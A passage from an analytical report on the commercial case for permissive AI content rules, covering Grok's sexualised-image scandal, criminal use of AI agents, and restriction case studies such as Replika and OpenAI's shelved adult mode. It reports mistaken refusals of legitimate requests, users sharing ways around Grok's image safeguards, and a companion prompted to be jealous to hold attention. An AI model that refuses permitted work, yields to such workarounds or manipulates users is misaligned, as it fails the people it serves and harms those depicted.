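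Most of the visible demand for permissive text models seems to be for fiction, much of it lawful when it depicts adults. The lawful share is uncertain, though, because the adult label doesn't separate lawful erotica from sexual material about children. Nudify services are the clearest exception, because they usually produce images that harm an identifiable person. A total for "adult AI" that included both their visitors and readers of erotic stories would be large, but it would combine demand that a developer might decide to serve with demand for a use that most leading developers expressly forbid.

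These records have no separate category for requests for help with crime. OpenRouter's classifier sorts text by subject, so it would probably count a fraudulent invoice as business writing and malware as programming. Estimating demand for this kind of help requires other evidence.

The people who want fewer mistaken refusals may outnumber those who want forbidden content. In Awan and colleagues' survey, about one in seven complaints concerned censorship, and the examples were of legitimate requests. That percentage can't be compared directly with OpenRouter's, which is a share of text rather than of complaints. But a mistaken refusal can affect any customer, including a nurse or a novelist who would never look for an uncensored model.

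### Criminal users

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers run software designed for testing an organisation's own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that the attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a developer's model.

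According to the NCSC, the attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary security measures would prevent nearly all of them. Attackers mainly gain speed, persistence and low cost. The agency counted incidents rather than customers, and one group running automated software can attack many organisations, so a small number of users could cause a sharp rise in attacks.

The developer of an open model may earn nothing from these users, because a criminal can download the model without paying. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces sell altered models and AI hacking services. The money from those sales goes to the seller, not to the company that trained the original model.

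A developer that hosted its own model and tolerated criminals could charge them, but it would need many of them to cover the expected penalty. In the earlier invented example, looser rules brought an expected penalty of $50 million a year, which equals the profit from about 42,000 criminals at $100 each per month. At $0.73 per million tokens, each would have to buy about 137 million tokens a month to bring in $100 of revenue, and more to cover the developer's costs. Some would pay with stolen cards, and the developer would have to return the money.

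Criminals might still benefit a developer indirectly by making its model better known or helping to improve it, but neither benefit looks large. The publicity would alarm business customers, and people who run a model privately send no data back to its developer. Security professionals are a more attractive market because they can pay openly for help with many of the same tasks.

The trade in illegally resold access also suggests that attackers want more than permissiveness. Some pay a middleman for access to commercial models even though they could use a free model with no effective restrictions, perhaps because the commercial models are more capable. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK's AI Security Institute had ever recorded, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If closed models stay ahead,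 a developer with a weaker model could drop all its rules and still lose some criminal customers to a stricter rival. However, Axios reports that open-weight models are catching up in cyber capability, which would give attackers less reason to pay for access.

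## Grok, a chatbot marketed as having fewer restrictions

Grok is the closest thing to a direct test of whether permissiveness gives an AI developer a competitive advantage. Elon Musk founded its developer, xAI, in 2023, several years after OpenAI and other rivals had started. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. xAI promised early on that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

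The promise of fewer restrictions could appeal to people tired of chatbots refusing harmless requests as well as to people who wanted forbidden content. Grok users in a small survey by Awan and colleagues rated its content policy as their main reason for choosing it. xAI loosened its rules most visibly on sexual content, so Grok's sales are weak evidence of how many customers want help with crimes or weapons.

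### Why xAI loosened its rules

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes xAI's deliberate attempt to catch up with ChatGPT. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network, and obtained internal documents. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular. At the time, it ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps. He also promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot.

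xAI had previously told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed this rule for at least some of them. The company asked the staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would see sexual and violent content, and it asked job applicants whether they were comfortable with explicit material. One employee said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. xAI was therefore changing the model itself as well as the terms of use.

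That summer the company released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. Ani's hidden instructions included the line "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and told it to expect the user's undivided adoration. Instructions for other companions told them to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. So any extra time people spent with these characters could be due to emotional pressure as much as to the sexual content.

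xAI also gave Grok's image and video generator a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. Few people were responsible for preventing misuse. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Herald Business, a Korean newspaper summarising a report by the technology publication The Information, puts the team at about six late that year. At X, safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal pictures of children or celebrities.

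Much of this account depends on anonymous former employees, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's questions. But according to both the documents and the interviews, xAI expected sexual content to attract users and hold their attention.

### The sexualised images of real people

People had been asking Grok to "undress" women in photographs since the spring of 2025. An employee who worked on the image generator estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. The problem grew in December, when xAI built its editing tools into X and made them available to anyone with an account. A user could now take a stranger's photograph from a post, ask Grok to put the person in a tiny bikini, and publish the result on X.

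X's existing defences were poorly suited to detecting newly edited images. The company usually found child abuse material by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images, and a newly edited picture would not be in it.

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. SpaceX later told investors that its models produced 10 billion images a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to Herald Business. At that rate, 3 million would be less than 0.1% of 11 days' output. Either the centre counted only part of what Grok produced, or the images behind the scandal were a tiny fraction of it, in which case xAI brought most of its legal trouble on itself for very little extra use.

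xAI tightened the rules in stages. It first limited image generation on X to paying users, which critics described as charging for abuse rather than stopping it. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal, and said that the separate Grok app would do the same. The Post found that American users could still make them in the app after the announcement. Musk said that Grok was supposed to allow nudity above the waist for imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film.

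There is little public evidence of what Grok was still producing late in the year. Virginia's attorney general alleges that people continued to make sexualised images of real people through the app and website, and that the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded instructions for getting around the limits. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued in November, so the safeguards were apparently working some of the time. SpaceXSI says that it prohibits explicit images of real people made without their consent and acts against the accounts of users who try to create them. It still has no general ban on pornography involving imaginary adults.

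### How much of Grok's use is sexual

In June 2026, Grace Kay and Theo Wayt reported in The Information that two recent xAI employees had estimated that sexual content made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. The estimate includes pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and other explicit activity (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Other outlets repeated it, including Engadget in *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (Bell, 2026), but all of these reports rely on the same two employees.

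Recent employees may have seen good internal data, but it is unclear from the quoted passage what they meant by "traffic". If they meant requests, a few heavy users could account for much of it, as with role-play on OpenRouter, and the figure would not show what share of users come for sexual content. The figure also combines lawful fiction with images that harm real people.

The estimate is far higher than the roughly 5% adult share of OpenRouter's traffic, but the two are compatible. Grok receives only about 3% of visits to chatbot websites. If 60% of its use is sexual and its visits are typical of its use, sexual use of Grok accounts for about 1.8% of all chatbot web traffic. Sexual use could therefore make up most of Grok's business but only a small part of the whole market. We would expect this if people use another chatbot for ordinary work and turn to Grok for requests that the other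 chatbot refuses.

People who want sexual content also care about price. Herald Business reports that users sent many pornographic requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it cost less than the general model.

### Users and downloads

Most figures on Grok's growth come from outside firms that estimate app and website use. Social Media Today gives AppMagic's download counts, which the Wall Street Journal first published. Similarweb's estimates appear in Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) and in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. SpaceX published its own count before selling shares to the public, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) compares it with the figure for the end of 2025.

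| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| App downloads in a month | Over 20 million (January 2026) | 8.3 million (April 2026) | AppMagic |
| Rank among chatbot apps by daily users | 2nd (January 2026) | 5th (April 2026) | Similarweb |
| Daily users on mobile | 13.9 million (March 2026) | 12.2 million (April 2026) | Similarweb |
| Monthly users of Grok's features | 89 million (end of 2025) | 117 million (end of March 2026) | SpaceX |
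| Share of visits to chatbot websites | About 3% (spring 2025) | About 3% (spring 2026) | Similarweb |

Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, found that Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in December. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that Grok's share of the chatbot app market had reached a record 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Musk boasted on X that Grok was reaching first place in one country's app store after another.

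The surge did not last. If AppMagic's January figure was also 72% above December's, Grok had nearly 12 million downloads in December, so April's 8.3 million was almost 30% below the level before the scandal. The comparison is rough because the two firms count differently and Sensor Tower's figure leaves out the last part of January.

Grok's daily users fell 12% in one month, which let Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek overtake it. This is better evidence that people left than the fall in downloads, since someone who installed the app in January had no need to install it again in April.

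SpaceX's figures look more favourable, with a rise of 31% in three months, but that period begins before the surge and ends before April's decline. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document filed with the American securities regulator before a share sale, also defines monthly users broadly, as anyone with an account who used the service at least once in 30 days. Someone who tapped the Grok button on X once in March counts the same as someone who talked to Ani every night. Even so, 28 million more people used Grok in March than in December, so some of the newcomers had probably stayed for at least a few weeks.

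Grok's growth also looks better over a full year than in the months after January. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* gives Similarweb figures in which Grok's monthly app users in the United States rose by 117% in a year. ChatGPT, the market leader, grew by 87% from a much larger base, while Claude grew by 349% and Meta AI by 435%.

### Paying customers

Grok has done worst at getting people to pay. The research firm Recon Analytics surveyed more than 260,000 American consumers and workers who use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% of respondents said they paid for Grok, compared with 0.173% a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*. More than 6% said they paid for ChatGPT.

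During the year between those two results, xAI released its companions, promoted its spicy mode, opened image editing to everyone on X and then put some of it behind a paywall. None of this raised the share of American AI users who paid for Grok, though the number of subscribers may still have grown along with the number of AI users.

ChatGPT has about 35 times as many paying customers as Grok in that survey, partly because it has a bigger audience. In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT and 8% said they had used Grok, a ratio of 5.5 to 1, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). If both surveys are right, a ChatGPT user is about six times as likely to pay as a Grok user. Company figures suggest a smaller gap. According to Osmonbekov's *Top analyst* (2026), 1.6% of Grok's monthly users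 pay, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. The two comparisons count users differently, but ChatGPT's users are much more likely to pay in both.

SpaceX reported 1.9 million paying Grok subscribers at the end of March. At the lowest American price of $10 a month, they would bring in $19 million a month, though some pay more for higher tiers. SpaceX's models were also generating 2 billion videos and 10 billion images a month. Even if none of the $19 million went toward images, it would come to less than one cent per video. Video takes far more computing than text, so heavy use of this kind may add more to costs than to revenue.

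Subscription revenue is one promising figure for xAI. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) reports that subscription revenue from Grok and X together rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, after rising by $365 million in all of 2025. The January paywall may have persuaded some people to subscribe. However, SpaceX does not separate the two products in that total, and X had 4.4 million subscribers of its own who may have paid for something other than image generation.

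X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the same quarter. SpaceX blamed a temporary problem caused by an overhaul of its advertising tools. Another possible reason, consistent with Madio and Quinn's model, is that advertisers didn't want their brands to appear beside images of undressed strangers. The revenue figures don't show which explanation is right. If the scandal caused most of the fall, it would have offset more than half of the quarter's gain in subscription revenue.

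The AI division, which includes X, took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion. Most of that loss probably has nothing to do with content rules, since training a leading model is expensive with or without them. But permissiveness didn't bring in enough money to prevent the loss.

### Other explanations for the rise and fall

xAI could offer Grok to everyone on X, an advantage that most small developers lack. SpaceX counts 550 million monthly users across X and Grok, and Social Media Today calculates that about 21% of them use Grok. A new company with the same rules for its chatbot but no social network would have reached far fewer people.

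Distribution through X explains the size of Grok's audience better than it explains the January surge, because X already had its users before then. The December change made image editing much more visible on X, but website visits had begun to rise in October, according to Similarweb figures that Aigazine reproduces. Direct visits grew from about 200 million that month to more than 310 million in January, while visits through other platforms hardly changed. At least part of the growth therefore began before the scandal, although the spicy mode and the companions were already available.

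Publicity probably mattered as well. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Grok climbed the app rankings as the controversy brought it wider attention. Some people must have installed the app to make the kind of pictures they had read about, and others out of curiosity, but download figures cannot separate the two groups.

Four explanations for the decline are plausible, and more than one may be right.

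- **New restrictions.** Social Media Today links the fall in downloads to the decision to limit some functions to paying users. This fits the timing. However, xAI introduced the paywall and the new content rules within weeks of each other, so some people may have left because they had to pay and others because Grok refused them.
- **Fading novelty.** Downloads usually fall after a burst of news. Curiosity alone would have brought them back to about the December level, however, and they seem to have dropped well below it.
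- **Weaker models.** Keith Snyder, an equity analyst, told Osmonbekov that Grok was behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and that other companies "can do everything better right now". This could explain why so few users pay, and why rivals overtook Grok in the spring.
- **The owner's reputation.** Musk's politics may put some customers off. But they were just as well known in January, when downloads peaked, so they are more likely to have kept Grok's audience smaller throughout than to have caused a sudden drop in April.

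If the restrictions were the main cause of the loss of users after January, part of that month's demand was for free sexualised pictures of real people, which xAI could not go on offering because they are illegal in many places. A rival that copied the feature would face the same regulators. xAI has continued to allow lawful erotica, so the loss of users does not show that people are uninterested in it. The rate of payment is stronger evidence against a large commercial gain, because it stayed flat for a full year in which explicit material was available.

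### Regulators and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations within weeks of the scandal. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Ireland's data protection regulator began an inquiry in February. In May, SpaceX told investors that it was still under investigation in the United States and other countries and had previously lost access to certain markets.

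Victims have also sued. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action in a federal court in California, in which a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abusive images and then trains Grok on them. If this were proved, xAI would be responsible for the material it used in training as well as for the images users generated.

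xAI argues that the users are to blame. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child abuse images, the first case it had brought against a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was at the same time defending itself against plaintiffs who argued the opposite. A court could find both responsible. A person who deliberately breaks through a safeguard has committed a wrong, and a company can still be at fault for building a weak one.

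Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Both states allege that the companies misled people about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Virginia also alleges a commercial motive. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote that for the defendants "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," and claims that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users.

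Virginia cites xAI's published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" as proof that someone was underage. Such instructions can reduce over-refusals, since a novelist who asks for a scene about a girl in a nightclub may well mean an adult. In an image editor that works on photographs of real people, the same assumption can let through seriously harmful requests. A rule loosened to help legitimate users of one product can therefore cause abuse in another.

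The possible penalties depend on how the courts count violations. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000. For 100 violations, the maximum would be $250,000 in Virginia and $2.5 million in Oregon, which are small sums for SpaceX. For 100,000 violations, it would be $250 million and $2.5 billion. Oregon has asked for each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic to count as a separate violation.

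Both states also want the companies to give up any money they made from the violations. That would reduce the incentive more than a small fixed penalty would, because a developer could not keep the profit. Proving how much of the revenue came from abusive images would be difficult, however. Both cases were unresolved on 2 December 2026.

### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among the risks of buying its shares. It warned that the modes could produce explicit material, misinformation and images made without consent, and could harm the company's reputation. Companies have to disclose such risks, and many never happen, so the warning does not mean that SpaceX expected these harms.

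The company had also set aside $530 million for possible losses in court as of December 2025. Only part of that relates to Grok's images, and SpaceX did not publish how much. If that part were a fifth, or $106 million, it would equal nearly half a year's revenue from Grok subscribers, assuming they all paid the lowest American price.

SpaceX also warns in its *S-1/A* that if X carries material users consider problematic, the number of users and the time they spend there may fall. Musk was hoping for the opposite when he told xAI to increase the seconds people spent with Grok. The studies of toxic posts on social media suggest that offensive content can either increase use or drive people away.

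SpaceX's purchase of xAI exposed SpaceX's owners to losses from Grok's mistakes. The owners of a small company can lose only what it is worth, but SpaceX is worth about $2 trillion and needs governments' permission to operate its rockets and satellite internet service. The Jerusalem Post, carrying a Reuters report, noted that it was unclear whether a regulator could shut all of SpaceX out of a market or only xAI. Even a small chance of a ban on the whole company would outweigh a few hundred million dollars in subscriptions.

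Investors still bought shares in SpaceX's June sale, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion. Snyder attributed 71% of the company's value to AI. But SpaceX had not told investors how much of Grok's use was sexual, and Gruber doubted that this was the business they thought they were buying.

### Grok at the end of 2026

SpaceX has been trying to make Grok more useful for work. It sells business versions, has partnered with Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, and is developing Macrohard, a platform of AI agents meant to do office tasks on a computer. Customers who want an agent to fix software or reconcile invoices care mainly about whether it can do the job, so looser rules on sexual content offer no obvious advantage. According to Ramp, which tracks business spending, xAI's adoption rate among companies was 3% in June, compared with 40% each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

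International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that Grok's growth had stalled by December. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, and Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users in August. Claude grew fastest in percentage terms. Its share of visits to chatbot websites rose from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October.

Anthropic prohibits the erotic chat that xAI promoted, yet Claude, which once had a smaller share of web visits than Grok, now has a much larger one. Users mostly praise Claude's usefulness for work, so its strictness about sex probably had little to do with its success. Still, its growth shows that a developer can refuse all such requests and expand quickly. SpaceX now earns more from demand for Claude than from Grok. Anthropic has agreed to pay it $15 billion a year to use its data centres, nearly five times what SpaceX's entire AI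 division took in during 2025.

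## AI companies that changed their content rules

Between 2021 and 2025, four companies each tightened one rule on an established product. These cases allow a clearer before-and-after comparison than xAI's, because xAI changed Grok's rules and price at almost the same time. OpenAI planned to loosen its rules by allowing erotica in ChatGPT, but shelved the plan.

| Product | What the company restricted | Where users could go instead | What the company did next |
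|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, 2021 | Sexual stories about children, with a filter that blocked much else | NovelAI and other story generators | Softened the filter within four months |
| Stable Diffusion 2, 2022 | Nudity in the training data | The previous version | Loosened the filter after two weeks |
| Replika, 2023 | Erotic role-play | Smaller companion apps | Restored it for existing users after seven weeks |
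| Character.AI, 2025 | Open-ended chat for users under 18 | Other chatbots, or a false age | Offered teenagers guided stories |

Good figures on cancellations are scarce. Most of the evidence consists of complaints, the growth of rivals and how quickly each company gave way.

### AI Dungeon and NovelAI

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues whatever story the player begins. The Utah start-up Latitude launched it in December 2019 and attracted 100,000 players that month, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

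Many players used this freedom for erotica. One player exploited a security flaw to download stories from four days in April 2021 and found words suggesting explicit content in 31% of a sample of 188,000. GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* reports that Steven Adler, the former lead, later recalled that an "uncomfortable amount" of traffic had turned into sexual fantasies.

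That April, OpenAI told Latitude to act because some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories about children. According to Latitude's account, *OpenAI and Filters*, the company could either hurriedly build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked adult sex and fantasy violence. OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, and Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut it down.

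Latitude built its own filter, and it worked badly. Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" could set it off. The system banned some people by mistake, and staff read private stories that it had flagged. Some of the banned players had not written the offending text. The game sometimes produced such text unprompted, because both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model contained similar material.

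Angry players claimed to have cancelled their subscriptions, but nobody published a count. In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories. It also agreed with OpenAI to send requests caught by OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking them, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier but kept the ban on sexual content involving children.

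NovelAI, a rival story generator, opened in June 2021, less than two months after the filter appeared. Kev reports in *NovelAI Review (2023) How good is the AI storyteller?*, without giving a source, that it had 40,000 users within three months. AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day when the revolt happened. The two figures measure different things, but if Kev's is roughly right, NovelAI quickly became a serious competitor. Other players moved to HoloAI, or to KoboldAI, which they could run on their own computers.

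Permissiveness does not account for all of NovelAI's growth. AI Dungeon still officially allowed sex between adults, and the players who spoke to the press objected to false alarms and to strangers reading their private fiction. Latitude could have kept many of them with a more accurate filter and better privacy, without lifting any of its bans.

### Stable Diffusion 2

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight image generator from the British company Stability AI. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) attributes part of the first version's popularity to how easily it produced pornography. For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI used a program to estimate the probability that each training image was unsafe, and kept only images below 10%.

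The filter removed many ordinary pictures of people along with the pornography, and users complained that the new model drew human bodies poorly. Stability AI acknowledged the problem and released version 2.1 about two weeks later, after further training with a limit of 98%. Many users stayed with version 1.5 anyway, and hobbyists kept building their own models from it. Stability AI could not withdraw the more permissive version 1.5 because users already had the weights, so version 2.1 had to compete with it.

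Version 2 also used a different component to interpret written requests, which made it worse at imitating named artists. So users had at least two reasons to reject it that were unrelated to wanting pornography. Justin Maier, who runs Civitai, a website where people share image models and pictures, told O'Brien that training on mature material made models better at depicting anatomy in general. Maier had a commercial interest in saying so, since Civitai allowed such material, but Stability AI's experience supports his claim. Restricting training data can make a product worse even for customers who never ask for anything forbidden.

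In 2025, under pressure from card processors and a new American law, Civitai blocked users from making deepfakes of real people. O'Brien reports that engagement dropped, but doesn't say by how much. This is one of the few cases in which a company banned a clearly harmful use, continued to allow other adult content and apparently lost activity. Some of the lost activity was presumably the abuse the ban was meant to stop.

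### Replika

Replika is a companion app made by the American company Luka. Paying subscribers could choose a romantic relationship with their companion, and Luka had advertised the app with sexual images. In early February 2023, companions began rejecting sexual advances. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children.

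Users reacted with grief as well as anger. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied the reaction through Reddit posts and experiments. They found that users felt their companion had become someone else. The more strongly users felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In another experiment, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

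Reddit posts overrepresent the most attached users, and De Freitas and colleagues did not measure how many people cancelled. But Luka had reason to worry about losing even a small group of users. Reuters reported in March 2023 that Replika had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. That is one in eight, compared with roughly one in 20 for ChatGPT in 2025. Romance was one of the main features people subscribed for, so the restriction affected paying users most.

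In late March, Luka let everyone who had joined before February switch back to the January version, but it did not give new users this option. Luka was therefore trying to keep its existing customers, and was apparently willing to do without new ones who wanted erotic role-play. Some unhappy users moved to smaller services such as Soulmate, which closed that September.

The feeling of loss also makes it harder to infer what users had originally wanted. The update changed a companion's personality overnight, and a user could grieve over that change without caring much about the erotic scenes. A new customer would not have felt that loss. Replika's experience is therefore better evidence that removing a feature hurts a company than that adding one would attract many customers.

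### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

Character.AI hosts chatbots that play characters, many of them created by users. It prohibited explicit content but still faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. It replaced the chats with Stories, interactive fiction in which teenagers choose between set options.

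The company said that fewer than a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users were minors, so it could lose at most about 2 million users because of the change. The true number may have been higher, because many teenagers give a false age. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told TechCrunch that earlier safety measures had already driven away much of the company's under-18 audience, and Anand expected more to leave.

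Teenagers who left had probably brought in little revenue, since few can pay for subscriptions themselves, although losing them would still hurt a company that sells advertising or hopes to keep them as adults. The restriction also applied to a type of conversation, whatever its content, so a 15-year-old who wanted to write a detective story with a favourite character lost access along with one who wanted a romance. The number who left would therefore be a poor estimate of demand for harmful content.

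### OpenAI's plan for adult content in ChatGPT

OpenAI, a market leader, considered a permissive feature for almost two years, and reporters learned a good deal about the arguments. Most of the inside information comes from the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, which relied partly on unnamed sources. The plan never reached customers, so it can't show how they would have responded.

#### From temptation to announcement

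In May 2024 OpenAI published a document saying it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow erotica and extreme gore "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said that OpenAI was not trying to create AI pornography and that deepfakes were out of the question (Michigan Public, 2024).

As late as August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the video journalist Cleo Abram that OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals. Asked for an example, he said that the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. According to 404 Media, Abram guessed that such an avatar would increase usage time, and Altman replied, "Apparently, it does."

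In October Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. OpenAI had largely banned mature content for three years, while Grok already had a flirtatious companion. Altman presented the change as a matter of principle, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the plan to age limits on R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). But he had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Journal's reporting.

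Outsiders disagreed about whether allowing erotica would help OpenAI's business. Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, told O'Brien that OpenAI earned little from subscriptions and that erotica would bring it "quick money". Qian's research had found about 29 million active users of chatbots designed for romantic or sexual relationships. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that the change would hurt OpenAI because parents would keep their children off ChatGPT.

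#### Objections and delays

OpenAI narrowed the plan before launch. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the first version would have written erotica but not produced explicit images, audio or video. This excluded the kind of images that had caused most of Grok's problems.

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to reverse this reliably, even for text. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Removing the restriction therefore cost money, because OpenAI had to replace one broad refusal with many finer distinctions.

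OpenAI also needed to keep minors from accessing erotica. Its program for estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so up to 12 million could have passed as adults, although not all would have looked for erotica. OpenAI said that its system met industry standards and that no such system was foolproof. A stricter setting would have misclassified more adults as minors and turned them away.

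Altman's announcement surprised his staff and came hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of advisers on wellbeing. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the plan. Its members feared that users would become emotionally dependent, and one, with earlier deaths of ChatGPT users in mind, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

Some employees objected too. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that the plan had contributed to their decision to leave, according to Business Today (2026). Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, had raised concerns and lost her job in January. TechRadar reports that OpenAI attributes the dismissal to an allegation of discrimination, which Beiermeister calls "absolutely false". Adler, by then a public critic, argued in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that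 OpenAI should first show it could manage visible harms to mental health.

OpenAI missed the December date and then a target of the first quarter of 2026. In early March a spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely to allow for long-term research on the effects of explicit chats. By then people at the company had discussed scrapping it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

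OpenAI has since moved further toward treating minors and adults differently. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language with users it classifies as under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). That could eventually make an adult version easier to defend. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the plan to allow adult content had no launch date in September but had not been cancelled, and ChatGPT could still refuse explicit requests. OpenAI had not launched the feature by early December.

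#### What the decision shows about the expected profit

The most direct evidence on profit comes from OpenAI's investors, some of whom asked why the company would risk its reputation for an erotic chatbot with "relatively small upside", according to the Financial Times' sources. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, also describes investors weighing that risk against the commercial gain. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) says that Grok's scandal spooked investors.

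A rough calculation suggests the "quick money" could be real but too small to offset the damage from a scandal. Suppose one in ten of Qian's 29 million users bought a new ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month. That would bring in about $700 million a year. If investors valued this revenue at ten times its annual amount, it would add $7 billion to OpenAI's value. OpenAI was worth $500 billion when it announced the plan, so a scandal that reduced its value by 1.4% would cancel the gain.

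One in ten is also a generous assumption. If the newcomers paid at the same rate as Grok's monthly users, 1.6%, the revenue would be about $110 million a year, and a fall of just over 0.2% in OpenAI's value would cancel it. Both estimates leave out the cost of long conversations and any added revenue from existing users who might stay longer or upgrade.

OpenAI's decision suggests that it reached a similar conclusion, at least for 2026. If it had expected erotica to transform its revenue, it could have paid for stricter identity checks and assigned more engineers to the filtering problem, but it chose to work on other things. It was also cutting back on side projects generally. In the same week it closed Sora, its video app, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned.

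OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence about demand. A company can expect millions of people to want a feature and still reject it because of lawsuits, technical problems or better uses for its staff. OpenAI had all of these reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. Altman's remarks suggest that he expected sexual content to increase use, and nothing in the reports contradicts this.

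The result would also differ for a smaller company, because even 1% of the $700 million in the example would transform a start-up worth $50 million. This fits the earlier model of a permissive niche. Tracey Follows, a futurist quoted by Axios, thinks OpenAI and its main competitors will leave the adult market to more entrepreneurial firms.

### How many users the restrictions drove away

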